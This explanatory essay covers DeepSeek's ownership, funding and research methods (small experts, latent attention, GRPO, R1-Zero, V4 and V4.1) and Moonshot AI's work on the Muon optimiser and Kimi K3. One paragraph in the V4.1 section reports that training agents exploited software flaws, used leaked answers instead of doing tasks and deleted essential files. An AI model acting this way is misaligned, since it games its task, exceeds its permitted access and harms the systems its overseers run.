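Both partnerships have the same general partner, a small consulting company that Liang 99% owns. Guo Wenqing (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's second funding round lands* that when 31 investors joined the second partnership, the company's share of the capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%. The company still decides how that partnership votes.

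The exception is the national AI fund, which put about 980 million yuan into the first round outside the partnership. In August 2026, WireScreen traced each registered shareholder to its ultimate owners and found that the fund held 0.28%. This was the only outside stake with a vote. Liang's share of the company's value was 81.6%. The commercial investors in the first round reportedly agreed not to sell for five years.

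The second round made these stakes smaller. DeepSeek issued new shares, which raised its registered capital from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan. If Liang neither bought nor sold any, his economic interest is now about

81.6% × 16.45 / 19.92 ≈ 67.4%

On the same assumption, the fund's stake has dropped to about 0.23%. Liang's share of the company's value has fallen by about 14 percentage points, but he has given up hardly any control. The fund owns far too little to outvote him, so any influence it has comes from the government behind it.

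In 2023 venture capitalists would not wait for a research laboratory to earn money. Three years later, much larger investors accepted a long wait with no say in the company. DeepSeek's success in between, especially with its R1 reasoning model of January 2025, gave Liang the bargaining power he had lacked.

### The leaked investor meeting

The best account of how DeepSeek works is a 42-page document of uncertain origin that spread through Chinese chat groups in July 2026. It is supposedly the transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors on 20 May. Yao (2026) explains in *This 42-page PDF really is very "Liang Wenfeng"* that software transcribed a recording of 3 hours and 44 minutes, and an AI tidied up the text without marking who was speaking. Yao found no public copy of the recording, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the document.

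The leaked transcript is probably genuine in substance. An institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it to Li and Wen (2026), who summarised it in *What did Liang Wenfeng talk about for 3 hours and 44 minutes?*. Liang's reported annoyance at the leak also suggests that he said something like it. Its similarity to his earlier interviews is weaker evidence, because a forger would have imitated them. Individual words and numbers may be wrong. In the version published by Huxiu, for example, the transcription software turned the model's name into "DDCP" in a story about a price cut.

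In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has no real organisation and that an unwritten shared vision holds it together. His own authority depends on winning agreement. Formal projects should take up no more than half of anyone's working time. In the other half, people choose what to work on and "no one manages them", according to the translation quoted in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026). Researchers have no performance targets and rarely work overtime. Liang says this is because people under pressure do poor research and because DeepSeek attempts few things.

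Liang compares early research to a lucky dip that anyone may try, since it needs ideas and only a few chips. In 2024 he described how one young researcher thought of a new way for a model to store what it has read, and how DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. At that time, anyone could use the main computer without asking permission, but managers assigned people and chips to an idea once it showed promise.

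This arrangement is easier to run in a small company. DeepSeek started with a few dozen people, some of them on loan from High-Flyer. The Hoover Institution traced 201 researchers through five DeepSeek papers, which gives a rough idea of the company's later size, although some may have left by then. Seed has at least five times as many people. Liang expects to divide DeepSeek into departments as it grows, with a stricter hierarchy in some and a loose structure for research.

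### What DeepSeek turns down

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on what he sees as the main path to AGI. The first steps were language models, then models that reason at length before answering. The current step is agents, which carry out tasks. After that he wants models that keep learning from experience as people do, then models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. The next model is meant first to help DeepSeek's researchers, because he thinks this is the fastest way to AGI.

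He therefore refuses to work on video generation, 3D graphics or models that simulate the physical world. He accepts that video is a good business but thinks it has little to do with how intelligent a model can become. LatePost had earlier reported, according to a summary in labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, that he was not investing heavily in image and video generation, so the transcript is not the only source for that claim.

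DeepSeek also made little effort to keep the users who rushed to its chatbot in early 2025. Liang called them sesame seeds compared with the watermelon to come, and said his colleagues at one point had not even wanted to maintain the service.

Liang's restraint is easiest to measure in DeepSeek's pricing. DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' software use them. It sets the price to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. Liang says an Nvidia chip lasts about five years, so it would earn six times its cost over its life, before subtracting the cost of electricity and research. He also says customers would use nearly as many tokens if the price doubled. If he is right, DeepSeek could almost double its API revenue by doubling its price.

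DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to keep its prices low. Liang says that other companies running DeepSeek's open models can't make a profit at his price, because their costs are higher. A much larger margin would give them room to undercut him. Even so, few companies raising money would tell investors that they charge less than customers would pay.

### Data labelling and the plan for survival

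Data labelling fits badly with the picture of free research. It involves writing example answers and judging a model's attempts, and difficult material requires experts. In the transcript as translated by The Low Down, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are doing it.

He says that DeepSeek lacks the capital to buy as much high-quality labelling as American companies do, and that experts cost as much in China as in the United States. Yet a few questions later he says that the shortage has little to do with capital, and that Chinese developers started late and need about a year to catch up. Money probably mattered more than he suggests in the second answer, since DeepSeek would be unlikely to have its most valuable people label data if it could easily hire others. It isn't clear whether these employees do the labelling in their assigned hours or in the half of their time that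 is supposed to be free.

An investor asked whether Liang could combine pure research with the demands of the capital markets. Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars in revenue from business customers in 2026, and thought $1 billion a year would roughly cover DeepSeek's costs. If technical progress stopped, the company would put all its effort into selling API access to its existing models, and he thought those sales could support a listed company.

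This plan would keep DeepSeek in business, but no longer as a research laboratory. It would also depend on rivals ceasing to improve at the same time, because if DeepSeek alone stopped, customers could soon switch to a better model.

Liang said DeepSeek had to think about survival because the government "won't give me a single cent". By November, state investors had paid about 29.5 billion yuan for shares over the two rounds. This was investment rather than a grant, but DeepSeek no longer depends only on private money.

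### Departures, products and a stock-market listing

Liang told the investors that he could give way on everything except keeping his team together. "As long as the team stays stable, I will certainly achieve AGI", he said, according to the Chinese outlet Elsewhere, which collected its own quotations from the meeting. He said DeepSeek lost far fewer people than its competitors and that the funding had greatly reduced the risk of departures. The valuation may have helped by giving a clear price to any shares staff held.

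Several well-known researchers had already left. Guo Daya, the lead author of the R1 paper, joined ByteDance's Seed in April 2026. A weaker source, besthub.dev's *DeepSeek Raises Record ¥50 B in First Round*, reports that Wang Bingxuan and Wei Haoran also left for better pay. The overall departure rate could still be low, but losing a lead author can matter more than that rate.

DeepSeek has also put more effort into products than Liang's remarks in May suggest. He said that a few people could maintain the API and that DeepSeek had no sales staff or even customer service. In October, DeepSeek combined its app, website, developer platform and agent software into a product department. Cui Tianyi, who had spent almost nine years at the trading firm Jane Street, runs the department.

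Li Na (2026) reports in *Yang Zhilin's taste, Liang Wenfeng's restraint* that the agent software, Harness, had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 plug-ins written by outsiders by 4 November. She expects product work and basic research to compete for the same engineers. Agents are the current step on Liang's path to AGI, so Harness is not the kind of side project he rejects. But someone still has to answer complaints and keep the system running, which does not advance the research.

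The company is also preparing to list its shares. In September it hired Yan Wentao, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse, as its first chief financial officer. A source told National Business Daily that DeepSeek had asked CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR market. Liu reports a plan to file the papers by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. In the transcript, Liang says that the founding staff never thought about the stock market, and that anyone who had would not have joined.

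### The five tests in 2023 and 2026

DeepSeek met the mission test in 2023, because Liang had bought the chips two years earlier and stayed out of applications while rival start-ups built them. Its stated aim of building AGI is weaker evidence, because it announced this only after ChatGPT, when such claims were easy to make. It still meets the test, because it has chosen not to pursue popular products or charge higher prices. The product department has not changed this so far, although it will give managers more reasons to put customers first.

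In 2023 one man owned DeepSeek, financed it and led its research, so he had complete control of its agenda. Nobody could stop him if he made a bad decision or lost interest. The investors have not changed this, at least on paper, and DeepSeek has kept far more control than DeepMind did when it sold itself to Google.

DeepSeek had enough computing power for the frontier work of 2023, but no guarantee that it could replace its chips. By May 2026 it was further behind, despite having more chips. Liang told investors that the whole 50 billion yuan would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones. The second round raised twice as much, but the export controls still apply. DeepSeek had no original results in its first months, so its claim to them depends on the models it released from 2024 onwards.

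DeepSeek's funding in 2023 came from a single hedge fund, which was willing to wait for a return but whose income depends on the markets. Outsiders have since invested a much larger sum, 136 billion yuan, and the first group of them agreed to wait five years. A listing in 2027 would bring in shareholders who can sell on any day. They could not easily remove Liang if he kept most of the votes, but a falling share price would make it harder to finance the next purchase of chips, as Zhipu has already found.

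## What DeepSeek's research added

DeepSeek publishes long technical papers, so outsiders can see what it took from others and what it added. This makes it a good case for the test of original results, which a laboratory passes when it is the first to produce a method that rivals then adopt. By early 2025 DeepSeek had changed how developers divide models into experts, store earlier text and train models to reason. Its 2026 models, V4 and V4.1, revised much of that work.

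### Smaller experts

Google researchers built the first very large mixture-of-experts language models between 2017 and 2021. Every expert was as large as an ordinary layer, and the router sent each token to one or two of them. DeepSeek's January 2024 paper, DeepSeekMoE, proposed splitting the experts into smaller ones and using more of them at once. A router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and picking eight of the resulting 64 takes the same amount of computation but allows 4.4 billion combinations, so each expert can specialise more narrowly. DeepSeek also kept some experts active for every token, so that the others would not all have to learn the same general knowledge.

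V3, released in December 2024, has 256 small experts in most layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

Developers usually add a penalty during training to keep the router from overloading popular experts, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. In a trial on a billion-parameter model, the error was 2.253 with this method and 2.258 with a penalty applied to each passage of text. But a penalty applied to a whole batch of text also gave 2.253, so the improvement probably came from looser balancing rather than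 the new mechanism.

Rivals quickly adopted the small experts. Alibaba used them in Qwen3, though without the ones that are always active. Moonshot AI based its Kimi K2 model on V3's overall design.

### Latent attention

A language model uses a procedure called attention to draw on earlier text. For each token, every layer calculates a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. To process a new token, the layer multiplies its query *q* by the key *kⱼ* of each earlier token *j*. It then turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

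*wⱼ* = softmax(*q* · *kⱼ* / √*d*), output = Σ *wⱼvⱼ*

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. A layer does this in many parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the program stores them in a key-value cache. This cache grows with every token, and a server needs a separate one for each conversation.

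V3 has 128 heads, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024, stores far fewer:

1. The layer multiplies the token's internal state *h*, a list of 7,168 numbers, by a learned matrix to get a summary of 512 numbers, *c* = *Dh*. The program stores only this summary.
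2. Two more learned matrices can expand the summary into the keys and values of all 128 heads, *k* = *Kc* and *v* = *Vc*.
3. The program doesn't have to write out the keys, because *q* · (*Kc*) = (*Kᵀq*) · *c*. It can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored summary.
4. Models usually record word order by rotating each key by an angle that depends on its position, which would break this shortcut. DeepSeek therefore stores the position in a separate key of 64 numbers that all the heads share.

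The total is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers. V3 has 61 layers, and each number takes two bytes, so the memory per token is

ordinary attention: 32,768 × 61 × 2 = 3,997,696 bytes, or about 4 MB

latent attention: 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB

*Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the same 57-fold reduction for a single layer. For a document of 128,000 tokens, the cache shrinks from 512 GB to 9 GB.

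The advantage over rival models was smaller, because most had already reduced their caches with a method from Google that lets groups of heads share keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 327 KB per token and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 516 KB, about five and seven times as much as V3. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) attributes a cache reduction of up to 93.3% to latent attention, a figure DeepSeek first gave for V2. It compares V2 with DeepSeek's first large model and includes the effect of rounding each stored number to about six bits. Without the rounding, the reduction is about 82%.

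Moonshot and Zhipu both adopted latent attention. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two methods from February 2025 for converting existing models to it, further evidence that other researchers found it useful.

### Learning from a group of answers

The standard method of reinforcement learning for language models, which OpenAI published in 2017, needs a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. The training program then reinforces answers that do better than predicted. In February 2024, in a paper on a small mathematics model called DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek removed the second model. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average score as the prediction. Answer *i*, with reward *Rᵢ*, gets the advantage

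*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the model gives four answers and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. The program makes every token of the right answer more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

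Wouter Kool and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam had proposed the central idea, using other attempts as the standard of comparison, in 2019. DeepSeek showed that it worked for mathematical reasoning in language models, raising DeepSeekMath's score on a common set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO has probably spread further than any of DeepSeek's other methods. Alibaba used it for Qwen3, ByteDance published a modified version, and the French company Mistral used another modified version for its first reasoning model.

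### The R1-Zero experiment

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but kept the method secret. Most researchers assumed a model would first need many examples of good reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek tested this assumption with R1-Zero, which it described alongside R1 in a January 2025 paper.

The researchers started from V3 as it was after pretraining. They trained it with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check, mainly in mathematics and code. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required place, and showed it no worked solutions. Over thousands of training steps, its answers grew from a few hundred tokens to around 10,000, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

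On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% before training to 71.0%. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives the final score as 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of the model's many answers to each problem.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. So for R1, the model DeepSeek released to the public, the researchers added some written examples before the reinforcement learning and more training after it.

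The experiment shows that rewards for correct answers can greatly improve a pretrained model's reasoning, but not that the model learned to reason from nothing. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that V3 sometimes reflected on its own answers even before this training. The *Nature* paper also acknowledges that V3's pretraining text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. This is different from the deliberate distillation that American companies accuse DeepSeek of.

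OpenAI had reached the capability first, and DeepSeek published a tested method that others could use to reproduce it. Moonshot published a similar method on the same day, so others would probably have had one soon even without DeepSeek.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's best-known number is the cost of training V3, which DeepSeek calculated from chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

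| Stage | Hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, and finished pretraining in less than two months. The cost figure covers only the final training run and, as the researchers state, excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, data collection, the cost of answering users, and the reasoning model that generated some of V3's post-training data. DeepSeek owned the machines and had already spent far more than that to buy them.

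With those limits, the number is plausible. Meta reported 30.8 million hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many. Llama uses 11 times as many parameters for each token and trained on a similar amount of text, so the mixture-of-experts design accounts for almost all of the difference. The *Nature* paper reports another $294,000 for turning V3 into R1, again for chip time only.

V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training it took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3. At V3's speed and price, pretraining would have cost about $16 million. The estimate is rough because V4 has a different design and its training was less stable.

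### V4 and very long texts

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, V4-Flash has 284 billion, and both can take in a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for V3. Agents need such a long context because they may work for hours and have to refer back to what they have read and done. Latent attention was not enough to support this length. It shrinks each token's cache entry, but *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out that the cache still grows in proportion to the text. Each new token's query also has to be compared with every earlier key.

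V4 reduces the number of entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes two kinds of layer, which mostly alternate:

- The first kind merges every four tokens into one entry, using a learned weighted average. A small component called an indexer gives each entry a rough score for relevance, and the layer reads only the best 1,024 in V4-Pro. In a text of a million tokens, it reads 1,024 of 250,000 entries.
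- The second kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them, which makes about 7,800 entries for a million tokens.

Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens unmerged, because recent text usually matters most. Each merged entry is a single list of 512 numbers that every head uses as both key and value, so V4 no longer uses latent attention in its original form.

When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4's cache at roughly 2% of that of a common design with shared keys and values. The merging may lose some detail. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 reliably found facts in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but was less accurate on longer ones.

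Researchers elsewhere had for years restricted attention to recent or selected tokens. DeepSeek introduced its indexer in V3.2 in 2025, and Zhipu then used it in GLM-5. The new step in V4 was to merge tokens and then select among the merged entries.

V4 also depends on two inventions from other organisations. One is ByteDance's Hyper-Connections, which mix several streams of information between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many such layers. If the mixing enlarged the signal by only 5% in each layer, the signal would grow about 20-fold over V4-Pro's 61 layers. DeepSeek therefore requires that no weight in the mixing table be negative and that every row and column add up to one. The program enforces this by dividing each column and then each row by its sum, 20 times. The mixing can then average the streams but can't amplify them, however many layers there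 are.

The other is Muon, a method that American researchers published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted for large models. After each batch of text, it replaces the adjustment matrix *UΣVᵀ* with *UVᵀ* so that no single direction of change dominates. DeepSeek improved the method for approximating *UVᵀ*.

V3's training had gone smoothly throughout, but V4's error repeatedly jumped, and going back to an earlier version of the model helped only for a while. The researchers found two remedies. They let the router choose experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters for a time after each jump, and they capped extreme values inside the experts, as OpenAI had done in an open model. They admit that they do not understand well why either works. This is skilled engineering, but without an explanation it is harder to know whether the remedies will work on a larger model.

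DeepSeek also changed how it combines different skills. It trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and the use of tools, with GRPO for the reinforcement learning. A single student model then wrote its own answers, and the training program moved its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. The quantity to reduce was

*L* = Σ *wᵢ* · KL(student ‖ specialist *i*)

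Here *wᵢ* is the weight of each specialist, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. This is distillation from DeepSeek's own models. Others had invented the method and usually compared only the token the student had chosen, to save memory. DeepSeek compared the probabilities of all possible tokens, more than 100,000 of them, which made training steadier.

### V4.1 and the cost of reading

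Agents read much more than they write, because every tool they use returns more text. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September, reduces the compute needed for reading. Of its 552 billion parameters, it uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which nearly all of the text that a user or tool supplies passes through only the first 20 layers. The last 20 layers compute their keys and values for this text from the output of layer 20. Only the last 128 tokens of the input pass through all 40 layers before the model starts generating text. This nearly halves the computation needed to process the input.

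The idea came from YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua, in which the upper layers all share one cache. DeepSeek changed it by giving each upper layer its own matrices for making keys and values. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) notes that this arrangement does not save cache memory by itself.

The memory savings come from sharing between layers. Only four of the 40 layers create long-range entries. Another 34 reuse them, and the first two layers read only recent tokens. Three of the four make one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth makes one for each token, so there are 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the indexer, and every number takes only four bits, or half a byte. The program also stores scaling factors, which take 32 bytes for the first group and 4 for the second. One entry therefore takes 256 + 32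 + 64 + 4 = 356 bytes, and the cache per token is

2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes

This is the figure DeepSeek gives. The table compares it with earlier models, leaving out the small store of recent tokens that V4 and V4.1 keep. The figures for the first model and V4-Flash are calculated from the ratios in DeepSeek's report. V3 could not actually read a million tokens.

| Model | Year | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
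|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first large model | 2023 | about 389,000 bytes | 389 GB |
| V3 | 2024 | 70,272 bytes | 70 GB |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | about 3,600 bytes | 3.6 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

DeepSeek passed some of the saving on to customers. At quiet times it charges $0.003 per million tokens for text already in the cache and $0.15 for new text, as Franzen (2026) reported for the news site VentureBeat. When an agent rereads the same code hundreds of times, most of the text is billed at the lower price.

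V4.1 also has a memory called Engram, a table of 196 billion parameters in which the program looks up rows by the last two, three or four tokens. The model can fetch information about a name or stock phrase from the table instead of working it out in its layers. The text alone determines which rows the program needs, so the program can fetch them in advance and keep the table in cheaper memory.

DeepSeek's researchers overstate V4.1-Flash's performance after pretraining when they describe it as fully on par with its predecessors, including V4-Pro. In their own tests, it scored higher than V4-Pro at writing short programs (79.4% against 76.8%), but lower on factual questions (42.3% against 55.2%) and on understanding long texts (45.2% against 51.5%), the use for which DeepSeek designed the small cache. Post-training may have closed part of these gaps. DeepSeek nevertheless announced that from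 14 September it would send all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1 model was ready.

The researchers write that V4.1's post-training contains "no algorithmic innovation". They credit nearly all the gains at this stage to better data and to practice tasks, many of which the model helped build. An update in July 2026 supports their account. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that new fine-tuning lifted V4-Flash above V4-Pro on independent tests without any change to the model's design.

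Users can set how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Training penalises long answers more heavily at low settings and compares answers only with others at the same setting. The reinforcement learning has also become slightly simpler. DeepSeek describes subtracting the group's mean reward but does not mention dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues had criticised that division in 2025 because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard.

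Training agents at this scale also caused security problems. DeepSeek ran millions of simulated computers at once, and some agents exploited recently published software flaws or found leaked answers instead of doing the task. Others deleted essential files. DeepSeek restricted what the agents could reach and treated a crashed computer as a failed attempt.

It is too early to say whether rivals will adopt the designs introduced in V4.1. SGLang, a popular free program for running models, supported V4.1 on the day of its release (LMSYS, *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1*, 2026). But its makers would do this for any popular model, so this support is weak evidence of influence on other laboratories' research.

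### Whether efficiency work counts as original

A sceptic could say that DeepSeek has mostly made other people's inventions cheaper. Google researchers invented the transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all language models use, and were the first to apply mixture-of-experts to language models at large scale. OpenAI was the first to show what reinforcement learning could do for reasoning. V4 and V4.1 add ideas from ByteDance, Moonshot and Microsoft. In the V4 report, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that their model was about three to six months behind the best American ones in reasoning. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and by that standard a smaller cache may look like a modest achievement.

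But DeepMind and OpenAI also built on other people's work, so borrowing does not by itself rule out a comparison with them. DeepMind's Atari program used a learning rule from Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis and a method from the early 1990s for replaying past experience. Researchers at the University of Alberta had built the software that turned the games into a test. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, used the transformer, a design Google had published a year earlier.

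The better objection is that DeepSeek's results did not introduce major new abilities, as some of DeepMind's and OpenAI's did. DeepMind's Atari program was the first to learn many different games from the screen alone, and OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. DeepSeek's latent attention let a model do the same things as before with less memory. DeepSeek came closest with R1-Zero, but OpenAI's o1 had shown similar abilities four months earlier. V4's perfect score on the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American university students, only equalled the best known result.

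Efficiency still affects what a model can learn. In reinforcement learning, a model must produce huge numbers of attempts, and using less compute for each one allows more practice on the same chips. Training agents on tasks that fill a million tokens would take far more computing resources without a small cache. It makes sense for a laboratory that can't buy all the chips it wants to look for new ideas in efficiency.

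DeepSeek passes the test of original results because rivals in China and abroad use its small experts, latent attention and GRPO. Unlike DeepMind in its best early work, it has not yet produced a model with an important ability that no other laboratory's model had.

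## Moonshot AI: a laboratory financed by venture capital

Moonshot AI raised its money from venture capitalists, the kind of investors who had turned Liang Wenfeng down. Yang Zhilin founded the company in Beijing in early 2023 with Zhou Xinyu, Zhang Yutong and others, according to Tencent Finance's *Moonshot raises $3.5 billion and nears a $50 billion valuation*. Yang had studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google and Meta. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after his favourite Pink Floyd album.

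### Kimi before and after R1

Yang had helped develop Transformer-XL, a model that could handle longer texts than earlier ones, and he compared a model's context to a computer's memory. Moonshot launched its chatbot, Kimi, in October 2023, and its selling point was its ability to process long documents. Users could upload research papers and financial reports for Kimi to analyse. A person who helped plan Kimi told Li Na that Yang himself had decided to focus the product on long documents.

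Moonshot's decision to put long context first delayed its research on reasoning. Flood Sung, a Moonshot researcher, wrote in February 2025 that the team had found early on that models could benefit from reasoning at length. But long reasoning takes time and many tokens, so the company worked on long context first and gave reasoning a higher priority only after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Sung's account is flattering to Moonshot because it implies that the company might have developed a reasoning model before OpenAI, but it also suggests that the cost of answering users influenced the research.

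In 2024 Moonshot's Kimi competed for users with ByteDance's Doubao. Moonshot bought users through advertising, though some of its product staff doubted that this made sense. In at least one month between September and December, it spent over 100 million yuan ($14 million) on this, according to a person who had seen internal reviews. That is about two and a half times the cost of chip time for the final training run of DeepSeek's V3. Many of the new users collected their reward points and never came back.

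By December the marketing staff had planned their campaigns up to February 2025. In January DeepSeek released R1, which attracted far more attention without comparable advertising. Moonshot's reasoning model, k1.5, came out on the same day and went almost unnoticed. The company soon changed its marketing plans, and an employee told Li that people there became a little more patient.

Moonshot then began publishing the weights of its main models, including Kimi K2 in July 2025. The European Open Source AI Index notes that Moonshot also released some of K2's training code, but not the whole training pipeline. At the end of 2025 Yang told staff that Kimi's products would focus on agents and no longer aim to have the most users.

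### How Moonshot made Muon work on large models

Moonshot's most influential research is on the optimiser, the part of a training program that determines how each parameter changes after a batch of text. The optimiser starts from the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. For about a decade, most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW. These methods divide each parameter's average gradient by that gradient's usual size, so that all parameters change by similar amounts.

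Adam treats every parameter separately, although most of a language model's parameters belong to matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts each matrix as a whole. Suppose the average gradient of a small matrix has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It is the sum of two patterns:

- a strong one, 4.5 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- a weak one, 0.5 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

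If these gradients are typical, Adam divides each number by its own size and gets (1, 1) and (1, 1), so the weak pattern disappears. Muon gives both patterns a strength of 0.5 and gets (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model learns from both. This may be why *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found Muon better at storing rarer associations.

Separating the patterns exactly would take too long on a large matrix. Muon therefore scales the gradient down to a matrix *X* and repeats one calculation, usually five times:

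*X* → 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XXᵀ*)*X* + 2.0315(*XXᵀ*)²*X*

A pattern with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 and then to 0.99, and after that it stays fairly close to one.

Jordan's group had shown that Muon worked on small models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., 2025) describes two changes Moonshot made to adapt it for large ones. The numbers in Muon's adjustment to a matrix have a typical size of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the matrix's longer side (1/64 when *n* is 4,096), so larger matrices would change more slowly. Moonshot first multiplies each adjustment by 0.2√*n*, which gives matrices of every shape about the same step size as AdamW and lets developers keep the settings they have already tuned for it. The second change, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step so that none grows without limit.

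*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* reports that, with these changes, Muon needed 52% as much computation as AdamW to reach the same error. A separate study, *Muon* (2025), found 48–52%. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used free program for training neural networks, reports smaller gains from other tests. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached its target about 25% faster. Muon also saves memory because it stores one running average per parameter, while Adam stores two.

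Muon caused a new problem in the attention layers of larger models, where softmax turns scores into weights. If one of two tokens leads by 5 points, it gets 99.3% of the weight, and if it leads by 50, the other gets practically nothing. Under Muon, the highest scores in some attention heads kept growing during training. Such a head attends almost entirely to one token, and its gradients can suddenly jump and disrupt training.

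A common remedy is to rescale every query and key to a standard size. This doesn't suit the latent attention that K2 took from DeepSeek's V3, because latent attention avoids writing out the keys in full. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip. After each training step, the program checks the highest score *S* in every head. If *S* is above a threshold *τ*, which Moonshot set at 100, the program multiplies the matrices that produce that head's queries and keys by √(*τ*/*S*). If the highest score is 400, the factor is √(100/400) = 0.5. Halving both the queries and the keys quarters their product, which brings the score back to 100.

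In latent attention, all heads use the same key for a token's position, so shrinking that key would weaken every head. QK-Clip therefore shrinks only the query of the head with the high score. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model, describes early tests of a clipping rule that also shrank shared keys. They shrank faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero.

K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to Moonshot's technical report, K2's error never spiked during training on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4, which was also trained with Muon, had repeated spikes. K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as V3's. If Muon's savings held at this size, training with AdamW would have taken almost twice as many, but the direct comparisons all used much smaller models.

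Moonshot's contribution was to make Muon reliable at a scale where an unstable training run can waste millions of dollars. Rivals have adopted it, so Moonshot passes the test of producing original results. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 with Muon, and DeepSeek scales its adjustments almost the same way, with a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2, as *MeqMuon* (2026) notes. Researchers are still finding drawbacks, and *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes one of them.

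### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model anyone had released. It can interpret images, and the company says it built K3 for long coding tasks, knowledge work and complex reasoning (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall than K3. It published results on 35 tests, which scaling01 (2026) examined in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests measured vision or agentic tasks. None measured performance on long texts, which had been Kimi's first selling point, or advanced mathematics, where early independent results were weaker.

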